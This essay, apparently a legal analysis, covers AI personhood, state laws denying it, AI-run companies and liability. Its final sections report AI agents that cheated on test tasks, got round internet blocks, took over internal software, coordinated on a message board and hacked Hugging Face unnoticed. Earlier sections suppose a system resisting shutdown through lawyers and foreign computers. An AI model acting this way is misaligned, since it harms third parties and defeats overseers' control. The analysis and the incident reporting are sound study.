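Hoel and Aguirre mainly fear that AI rights would take power away from humans. They think almost any rights would start a slippery slope towards what they call a "rights monster". Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, gives the example of voting, where copies of AI systems would soon outvote humans. He expects companies run by AI to be a short cut to rights, because American companies have gained many over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI manager could use them. AI systems can also argue for their own rights, which no company can do without people to speak for it.

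It is doubtful that granting AI systems a few rights would lead to granting them many. Companies have been legal persons since at least the Dutch East India Company of 1602, and they still cannot vote. Brakel, in an article published by the institute that Aguirre leads, separates "thin" personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from "thick" personhood, which includes political rights. A legislature could grant the thin kind and refuse the thick kind. Copying matters much more for thick personhood, because a million copies of a voter would have a million votes, while a million copies of a system with $1 million would still have $1 million between them.

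However, it might find that limit hard to maintain. Companies acquired constitutional rights gradually through court cases, and no legislature planned the result. Scherer, who defends the basic idea of corporate personhood, called the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which freed companies to spend on elections, "a horrible decision". An AI system with money and the right to sue could bring such cases itself, and Brakel expects that some would succeed.

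Hoel also argues that rights are by nature freedom from control. Milei, by contrast, argues that personhood would bring AI systems inside the law, where the authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned him in the Financial Times that personhood would give AI systems a master key to the economy, with no human being left to hold accountable. Milei assumes that the authorities could still do these things to a superintelligent system, which is the point in dispute.

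In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask what American law would do if an AI system had the full rights of a natural person, including a right to continued existence, and seemed dangerous. They conclude that the law would allow a mandatory off-switch, with periodic safety reviews, in nearly every situation that matters, because courts already weigh one person's rights against the safety of others. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify, but the operator could suspend the system and store its state so that it could be restarted. They do not support building such systems, and offer the argument as a plan in case somebody does.

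A right to exist might not prevent an AI system from being shut down, but owning assets could make a shutdown harder. The system could hire lawyers to contest each suspension, pay for computers in other countries, or become so important to the economy that no official dared to switch it off.

Hoel and Aguirre propose keeping every AI system under a natural person's control, registering it and requiring that courts can read its decisions. They also recommend building AI on networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it rights does not wrong a sentient being. Registration would be useful however capable the AI is. But readable decisions, like a board's briefing papers, can leave out important information.

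### A system that outcompetes every firm

Suppose a legislature has given a superintelligent system the thin bundle of rights, which lets it own assets, make contracts and sue. Nobody owns the system. It has earned $10 billion by designing medicines, and it outperforms human firms in every business it enters. It breaks no law, and its customers benefit from dealing with it.

This meets the standard set by the accountability argument, since anyone the system injures can sue a defendant able to pay. Salib and Goldstein's conditions also seem to hold at first, because the system needs human power stations, customers and courts and so has good reasons to avoid conflict with humans.

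Suppose the system reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 40% a year, while the rest of the world's wealth, say $500 trillion, grows by 3%. After about 35 years it owns as much as everyone else together. If its wealth doubles every year instead, this takes about 16 years. No real firm has kept up such growth for so long, but the system might, because it is better than all its competitors at everything, which no real firm has been.

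When a billionaire dies, her heirs divide the estate, and a company's profits eventually go to shareholders, who spend them. An AI system that owns itself has no heirs or shareholders, so apart from taxes and what it pays for labour and supplies, nothing it earns need ever return to a human being. Medieval kings faced a milder form of this problem with monasteries, which outlived their members and seldom sold land. In 1279 Edward I of England banned further transfers of land to the Church, and in practice such transfers then needed a royal licence.

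Ordinary competition law would not generally limit how much wealth and power an AI system with legal personhood could gain. It mainly restricts mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power, and in the United States a firm that wins a monopoly simply by being better has done nothing illegal. A legislature would have to change the rights and duties that come with the system's personhood. It could cap the system's assets, tax its profits heavily, end its personhood after a fixed term, or bar it from political spending and from owning power stations and chip factories.

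Such limits reduce the value of peace to the system. In Salib and Goldstein's game, if trade adds 2,500 to the system's 3,000, it prefers peace to a surprise attack worth 5,000. A 30% tax on those gains cuts its total to 4,750, so it prefers to attack. Without limits, though, the system can gradually buy whatever it used to need from people, until trading with them is worth little to it. It would also know that the richer it became, the more a government could gain by confiscating its property.

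Human ownership, as in the A-corp or Brensing's holding company, would solve the problem of profits that never return to people. But the system would then have less of its own to lose, and so less reason to cooperate. No version of the bundle of rights removes both dangers, and it is not clear how large either would be. A legislature that wanted to grant property rights would at least have to write the limits into the first grant, while the system still needed its customers. Adding them twenty years later would mean taking property from a system with better legal advice than the legislature's.

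## Laws that deny AI personhood, and how far they reach

Four American states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Legislators have introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, and no others have passed. But an AI system can run a company without being a legal person, and a company from one state can generally do business in all the others. A state that denies AI personhood may still have AI-run companies doing business there.

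### Four laws

Idaho's law was mainly about farm animals and natural resources. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that the farming industry had told the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, that personhood for animals could harm its business. She acknowledged that nobody was campaigning for animal personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". She cited a robot brothel in Texas, which never opened, as an example of the danger from AI. The first draft denied personhood to all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included human beings and companies. The final text, in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), specifies "nonhuman" animals and preserves the status of business entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

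North Dakota's bill originally denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI, but legislators replaced the ban with a definition. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" includes organisations and government agencies but not AI. This definition governs how courts read the state's statutes, but it does not stop the legislature from giving AI systems rights in a new one.

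Utah has the strictest of the four laws. It forbids courts, agencies, local councils and the legislature to grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, so the ban covers a commercial status like a company's. The ban probably still allows individual protections. During the debate, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that Utah could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person, and the same reasoning would allow Kurki's ban on cruelty to robots.

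The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued over the Utah law in January 2025. The group called the law a "legislative attempt to mandate legal conclusions" in its complaint, which Jake Davis quotes on its website. A judge dismissed the case that May, ruling it not fit for a court to decide, according to Liebman, so no court has ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

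Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, and became law in April 2026. According to the official summary, in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, the law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". The law firm Orrick's summary adds that "human being", "life" and "natural person" also exclude AI. The sponsors were worried about companies appointing AI chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but neither the official summary nor Orrick's mentions a rule about AI holding company office.

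| State | Status in December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Denies AI personhood |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to recognise AI as a person |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI from the definition of "person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2, stalled in the Senate | Would deny AI personhood |
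| Ohio | Introduced September 2025, not passed | Would deny personhood, declare AI non-sentient, and bar it from company office and property |
| Missouri | Two bills, neither apparently passed | Much the same as Ohio |
| Kentucky | Proposal for the 2027 session | Would exclude AI from the definition of "person" |

Some of these proposals will return. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, told HPPR (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026) that he would look for ways to bring back some of his AI bills. Missouri's House bill followed a similar one in 2025. Ohio's bill will lapse when the 2025–26 General Assembly ends unless both houses pass it first. Washington and South Carolina have considered bills with Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, which includes AI, weather and astronomical objects.

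### Ohio's broader bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the only one of these texts to name superintelligence. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", regardless of "classifications such as artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence, or generative artificial intelligence". A system would therefore remain covered however capable it became.

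The bill would declare every such system "nonsentient" and void any marriage to one. It would also void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity". AI systems could not own property. Anything they produced would belong to the person responsible for their "development, deployment, or operation", but a different company may be responsible for each. If the bakery chain's agent devised a profitable recipe, the model's developer, the software supplier and the bakery could all claim it.

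The owner or user of a system would be responsible for harm it causes, and developers would also be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research office, Strohacker (2025) notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's makers did not anticipate, but never uses the term. The drafters seem to have meant to deal with unanticipated behaviour, which is the hardest case for liability law.

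The definition also covers too much. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still legally marry. A court would surely say yes, but the drafters could have avoided the question. At a hearing on Missouri's very similar Senate bill, the state Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment (KBIA, *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*, 2026).

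### Blaming the AI

Sponsors of the newer bills mostly want to keep people from blaming the AI. Maynard told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that because AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to stop criminals from using AI to escape responsibility, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agrees that personhood would let developers argue that they are not responsible for their AI systems.

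No American court or legislature has recognised an AI system as a person, so nobody can yet escape liability by arguing that the AI is legally responsible instead. A fraudster who uses AI is as guilty as one who uses a telephone. The harder cases are those in the responsibility gap, where AI causes harm but no person is clearly responsible. Denying AI personhood does not by itself close this gap, though Ohio and Missouri at least name someone who must pay. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, reports that some legal scholars think people may soon need to pursue the AI itself as well as its maker. Froomkin thinks it would help victims more to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the two have very different liability rules.

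The bans may be more useful against gradual change, because a clear statute makes it harder for state judges to extend rights to AI systems case by case, as courts did for companies. But it would not bind a federal court deciding what the Constitution means by "person".

### An answer with no way to reopen it

Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects that these laws permanently settle a question that is still open. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), he points out that none of them has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems would have some inner experience within a decade.

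Rost concedes that such odds don't require precautionary laws, but he worries that officials will stop asking. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96%, although Congress had not banned that research. Rost suggests that bans on AI personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a report from a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

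These laws may not need an expiry date, because any legislature can repeal a statute. Even Utah's ban, which binds its own legislature, lasts only until a later session changes it. Tennessee took less than 15 months to turn its bill into law, and a repeal could be as quick. An expiry date would also give a company that wanted its AI recognised, or a persuasive AI system, a fixed date to plan a campaign around. Wrongly refusing personhood is easier to undo than wrongly granting it.

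For personhood, I think that reply mostly succeeds.

A legislature is entitled to decide who has legal personhood, but sentience is a question of fact. Alexander and Simon point out that the law stops people from marrying animals without declaring that animals have no feelings. If an AI system turned out to suffer, Ohio's declaration would stand in the way of protecting it, since the declaration applies "for all purposes". When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, the Ohio sponsor answered "imago dei", the doctrine that God made human beings in his image.

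### The internal affairs doctrine

Suppose Delaware enacts its draft law, and an AIC with an AI manager sells flour to bakeries in Utah and Ohio. Utah's ban on AI personhood would not stop the AIC, because the AIC is the legal person and the AI manager only acts for it. The Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee laws have the same gap, though Idaho's law is slightly less clear because it expressly protects only entities that the state recognised before July 2022. According to Liebman, Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that operate through AI.

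Ohio's bill would bar AI managers from "any" legal entity, which on its face includes those chartered in Delaware. But an Ohio court would also have to consider the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state that chartered a company governs the relations among the company, its owners and its managers, wherever it does business. If the board of a Delaware corporation based in Texas dismisses its chief executive, Delaware law determines whether the board had the power to do so. The US Supreme Court explained in 1982 that without this doctrine, a company could face conflicting demands from several states.

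Who may manage a company is an internal matter, so the Ohio court would probably accept the AI manager. It might refuse if it thought Ohio had a much stronger interest in the question. California, for example, applies some of its own shareholder rules to out-of-state corporations that are mostly Californian in business and ownership, although Delaware's Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2005. If the Ohio court declared the appointment void, the bakeries might suffer, because the AIC could argue that nobody had validly signed its contracts with them.

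The doctrine does not cover harm to outsiders. If the flour made people ill in Ohio, they could sue there under Ohio law. However, most courts use the chartering state's law to decide whether an owner must pay a company's debts, so the AIC's liability shield would probably still apply in Ohio. An Ohio court could award the victims $20 million, but how much they could collect would depend largely on Delaware's minimum capital requirement.

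### Competition for registrations

Founders can choose which state's company law applies to them without moving their business, so states compete for company registrations. New Jersey was the most popular choice until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its rules and companies turned to Delaware. In 1977 Wyoming created the first American LLC, and within about 20 years every state had its own version. In 2021 Wyoming also passed a law allowing smart contracts, which are self-executing computer programs, to manage LLCs.

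The legal scholar William Cary argued in 1974 that this competition was a race to the bottom. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so states had to offer good rules to attract business. Winter's argument applies only to people who can set a price on the risk. An investor can refuse to buy shares in an AI-run company, but someone living downstream of its factory can't refuse the risk it creates. Even if competition produces good rules for shareholders, it gives states little reason to protect other people the company might harm, many of whom live elsewhere.

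Countries compete too. Argentina's proposed non-human corporation could presumably trade abroad, since American and British courts normally recognise a company that exists under the law of its home country. But a Utah court might conclude that a company which AI agents both own and run is "artificial intelligence" under another name, though no court has faced the question.

Germany has traditionally applied the law of the place where a company has its head office, but it must recognise companies from other European Union states, and a 1954 treaty extends similar recognition to American ones. A Delaware AIC would therefore have a good claim to do business in Germany, even though a GmbH may not have an AI director. A superintelligent manager could compare the company law of every jurisdiction and register a new company in the most permissive one before stricter jurisdictions could change their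 laws.

### Refusing recognition

A state could refuse to register AI-run companies from elsewhere, but this would have limited effect. The Revised Uniform LLC Act does not let a state reject an out-of-state LLC merely because it was formed under different law, so states that have adopted the Act might have to amend their statutes. The federal Constitution also limits a state's power to exclude a company that only sells into the state from outside. In most states, an unregistered company cannot sue in the local courts until it registers, but its contracts remain valid.

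German courts have used a stronger sanction. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company based in Germany as a partnership rather than a limited company, which made its owners personally liable. If an American state did the same to an AIC, the owner would lose limited liability, which is the main reason to form an AIC. Delaware would probably object, and it is uncertain whether the Constitution would allow the sanction. It would not work against a company with no owners, such as Bayern's LLC without members.

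### Congress and federal company law

Congress could set one rule for all fifty states, because its power over interstate commerce covers nearly every sizeable company. It has already overridden state company law in places. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports personally, whichever state chartered it. A similar statute could require every company to name a human responsible for its AI systems. This would be easier to pass than a full federal company code, which Delaware would fight. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of corporate law is "the thing that could kill" Delaware's chartering business.

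Federal law could also weaken the state bans. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing any state, HPPR reported. Maynard believes his bills are safe because they do not regulate business. The Ohio and Missouri bills are more open to challenge because they place duties on developers and owners.

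In the autumn of 2026, Congress was more interested in AI developers and in Delaware's plans, the subject of Comer's letter, than in company law generally. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would make a superintelligent manager unlawful in every state. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

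The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. It may get a hearing after Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but it would still have to pass the Senate and be signed by a president who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI.

### A treaty

The Sanders–Casar bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. An agreement on AI-run companies would be narrower, but the precedent is discouraging. The 1956 Hague convention on recognising other countries' companies never came into force because too few countries ratified it.

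A treaty would also have to deal with countries that stayed out, since one of them could charter AI-run companies for the whole world. The members could agree to deny those companies bank accounts, property titles and access to their courts. Registering in the outside country would then be worth much less, if the members included the main financial centres. But the founders could instead hire human directors and register an ordinary company in London or Delaware. If the directors approved everything the AI system proposed, the company would comply with the treaty and with every state law and bill in the table above.

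## Who is liable when an AI system acts on its own

Someone injured by an AI-run company probably cares more about who has to pay her than about who managed it. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so she must find a person or company to sue, and a legal ground for holding them liable for something no human decided to do. This was mostly a subject for law journals until 2026, when several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

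### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, one of them an internal research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat.

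Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score them. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI did not pay them for the investigation, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details.

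According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July its agents used other people's login details and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copy four private collections of code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. The company says it noticed suspicious activity itself on 19 July, while California's attorney general has written that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In either case, the attack had ended before OpenAI found out.

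The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. The agents did not hack LASST, which bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent dealing with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as a basis for suing in a 2023 case about a medical association. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

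California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal wrong that covers conduct harmful to a whole community, such as polluting a river. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks.

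OpenAI has said publicly that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on California's claims. Neither suit asks for damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover them.

### Negligence

Besides carelessness, a claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that the carelessness caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

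*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the hacking tests for a month would have cost OpenAI $2 million and that a break-out would have done $30 million of damage. If the chance of a break-out was 5%, the expected damage was $1.5 million and OpenAI could reasonably have carried on. At 20%, it was $6 million and OpenAI should have stopped. A negligence claim would therefore depend on how many warnings OpenAI had received, and it had received several.

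On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get round a block on internet access because its task, again by mistake, required that access. Within a week, agents were leaving each other notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which the staff on call traced to a hacking test. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI took that software offline, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

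In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He has not pleaded negligence, but his nuisance claim involves a similar calculation, since he argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

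OpenAI's best reply is probably that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's product, and that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack before. Hugging Face's chief executive called it "very weird and unprecedented". But courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in favour of a boy who was burned after knocking a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workmen had left open. Nobody could have expected the lamp to explode, but burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children. If a company trains agents to hack and some have already escaped, an unauthorised intrusion somewhere is about as foreseeable as a burn. On the facts published so far, I think Bonta has the stronger argument here.

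OpenAI might also have argued that its agents' own decisions broke the link between its conduct and the harm, as a stranger's deliberate crime sometimes does. AB 316, a California statute in force since January 2026, rules out that defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). So OpenAI cannot defend itself in a California court by saying that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", as it did in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the claimant still has to prove carelessness.

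Foreseeability would be much harder to prove with a superintelligent system. Suppose a bakery tells one to cut the cost of yeast, and it breeds a strain that spoils crops on neighbouring farms in a way no biologist had thought possible. The farmers could not show that a reasonable baker would have foreseen harm of that kind. They could define the kind of harm more broadly, as any damage the system does in ways we do not understand, but then every harm would be foreseeable and negligence would in effect become strict liability. They could also argue that using the system at all was careless. Judges are reluctant to accept that argument, because they usually consider how carefully a defendant did something and leave legislators to decide whether anyone should do it.

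Some victims would lose in court even if the defendant had been careless, because negligence law seldom covers financial losses without injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Developers who lost a week's income because an AI attack had shut down a service they relied on would probably lose too.

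### Product liability

Under strict liability for defective products, a claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless. She must still prove that the thing was a product, that it was defective when it left the maker, and that the defect hurt her.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Victims' families, survivors and others have filed 41 lawsuits against the company over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, saying it should have warned the police about the killer's conversations. In November it asked a federal judge to dismiss the suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a fixed, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). American courts have not settled whether chatbots are products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted that the Character.AI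 app was a product for the purposes of the complaint's design claims. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes strict liability among its ten counts, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

Even a ruling that AI models are products would do little to help Hugging Face. Strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or supply products, and OpenAI kept the model behind most of the attack in-house. A developer that kept its most powerful system for its own use would not be covered, though such a system could do as much damage as one on sale.

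The meaning of "defective" also becomes uncertain as AI systems improve. California judges a design either by what an ordinary user would expect or by whether its risks outweigh its benefits. In many other states, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design. An AI system that drives delivery vans might cause one death per billion miles, compared with about 12 for American drivers, and then kill a pedestrian whom any human driver would have seen. An ordinary user would not expect that, but the system is far safer than a human driver. Where the law requires an alternative design, the victim's family would have to propose one for a system that perhaps no human understands. Their best option might be the same system with tighter limits, such as a lower top speed near schools, because a court can judge a limit without knowing how the system makes decisions.

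### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law.

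The claimant must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court deciding whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect must take into account the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product through updates can be liable for defects that appear later. If the claimant's case is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

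The directive protects only human beings, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for business, and the loss of private data. Hugging Face could not claim under it, and neither could someone whom an AI agent had persuaded to hand over her savings.

Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have let anyone discover the defect, though a member state may remove this defence in some circumstances. If a superintelligent system could have found a defect in itself that no human could have found, a court would have to decide whether the knowledge of the time includes what only a machine could work out.

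A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and to order suppliers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Governments and the Parliament did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A European business harmed by an AI agent must therefore rely on its own country's fault rules, with no special help in proving what happened inside the system.

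### Dangerous activities

Anyone who blasts rock or keeps a tiger is liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were. Under the American Law Institute's most recent restatement of tort law, which courts often consult, this rule applies to an activity that is not in common use and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. The claimant then has to prove only that the harm came from the risk that makes the activity dangerous.

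Ordinary AI agents probably fail this test because so many people use them. Evaluating a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is a much better candidate. Only a few companies do it, and OpenAI's experience in May, June and July suggests that normal precautions do not always contain the agents. Hugging Face suffered no physical harm, but a hospital in the same position might.

This route is awkward for a developer. Arguing that no reasonable precaution would have contained the agents amounts to describing an abnormally dangerous activity, while arguing that proper containment works lets the claimant ask why the developer did not use any. OpenAI's technical report takes the second line, concluding that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The company had left them off to measure what the models could do, which is a real reason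 but does not explain why it had no other monitor good enough to notice a two-day attack.

The law on animals suggests a compromise. In many places a dog's owner is strictly liable only if she knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI would make a developer strictly liable for a model's escapes after the first one, so OpenAI would have been on notice from May. However, a developer could avoid liability under this rule by not looking for losses of control, while the one that counted 80 of them would be penalised. Wijk and colleagues wrote that a similar worry influenced their editing, because a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

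### When the system does an employee's job

An employer can be liable for its employees' wrongs however carefully it chose, trained and supervised them. The claimant must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, which mostly depends on whether the employer could control how the work was done, and that the wrongdoer was acting within the scope of the job.

If an employee who does the bakery chain's buying breaks into a supplier's computer to see its prices, the chain will often have to pay, but if an AI agent does it, the supplier has to prove that the chain was careless. An AI agent is not a person and so cannot be an employee. The American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt therefore lists vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's wrong, among the difficulties facing anyone who sues the founder of an AI-run start-up.

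A court could extend the rule by analogy, but it would then have to decide whether OpenAI's agents had been doing their job. They were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set them, but many reasoned beforehand that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. That would probably not protect OpenAI from liability. An employee who breaks the rules to get her employer's work done is usually still acting within the scope of her job, unlike one who slips away to rob a shop for herself.

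The court would also need a standard for judging the agent's conduct, since vicarious liability depends on the employee having done something wrong. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions, and that the law should therefore hold them to objective standards of conduct. If the standard were what a careful person would have done, it would excuse harm that a superintelligent system could easily have prevented, since such a system could avoid many accidents that a careful person could not. A higher standard would require expert witnesses who understood what the system could do.

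The control test is a bigger problem for applying vicarious liability to AI systems. Businesses are generally not liable for independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work. A more capable system needs fewer instructions and is harder to supervise, so it more closely resembles a contractor. If courts applied the test strictly, an operator's liability would shrink as its system became more capable. A legislature that extended vicarious liability to AI systems would do better to drop the test and make operators liable for any system they choose to run.

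### Criminal law

Proving a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt is easy when a person uses an AI agent to commit a crime, because the law treats that person like someone who sends a small child to steal. It is much harder when nobody wanted the crime to happen.

California's hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission. LASST relies on this law in its civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit in the course of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit, but no employee of OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Some federal courts have added together what different employees knew, most famously in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. The staff on call in June knew that agents were using a message board to get around the network, but the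 leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp its significance. Together, what they knew might amount to knowledge of a serious risk, but not of the attack itself, because no one at the company knew about it.

Recklessness, meaning consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, would fit the facts better. A legislature could make it a crime to run dangerous agents recklessly or without certain safeguards, and prosecutors would then not have to prove what an AI system intended. Delaware's draft instead presumes the intent of an AIC's agent.

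For now, criminal liability tends to fall on the person nearest the system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She probably deserved some blame, but she had not designed the car, which failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. A director or night-shift engineer at an AI company could likewise be held liable for a system they had formal authority to stop but no real chance of understanding in time.

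Prosecutors have begun to investigate AI developers. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a mass shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. That case concerns help that a chatbot allegedly gave to a human killer, who could have the guilty mind that is missing in the Hugging Face case.

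### Which of the copies did it

OpenAI ran all 700 agents, so it hardly matters in law which of them attacked Hugging Face. It would matter a great deal if the agents had belonged to 300 different customers.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Greenblatt's short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly known model, and most of the rest to the internal model. One agent gave itself a name and organised much of the cheating, sending about 10% of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Another found working login details and helped to start the attack, but vetoed a plan to trick people into granting access. At least one judged the activity malicious and did not take part. Readers of the investigation singled out this passage on the forum LessWrong.

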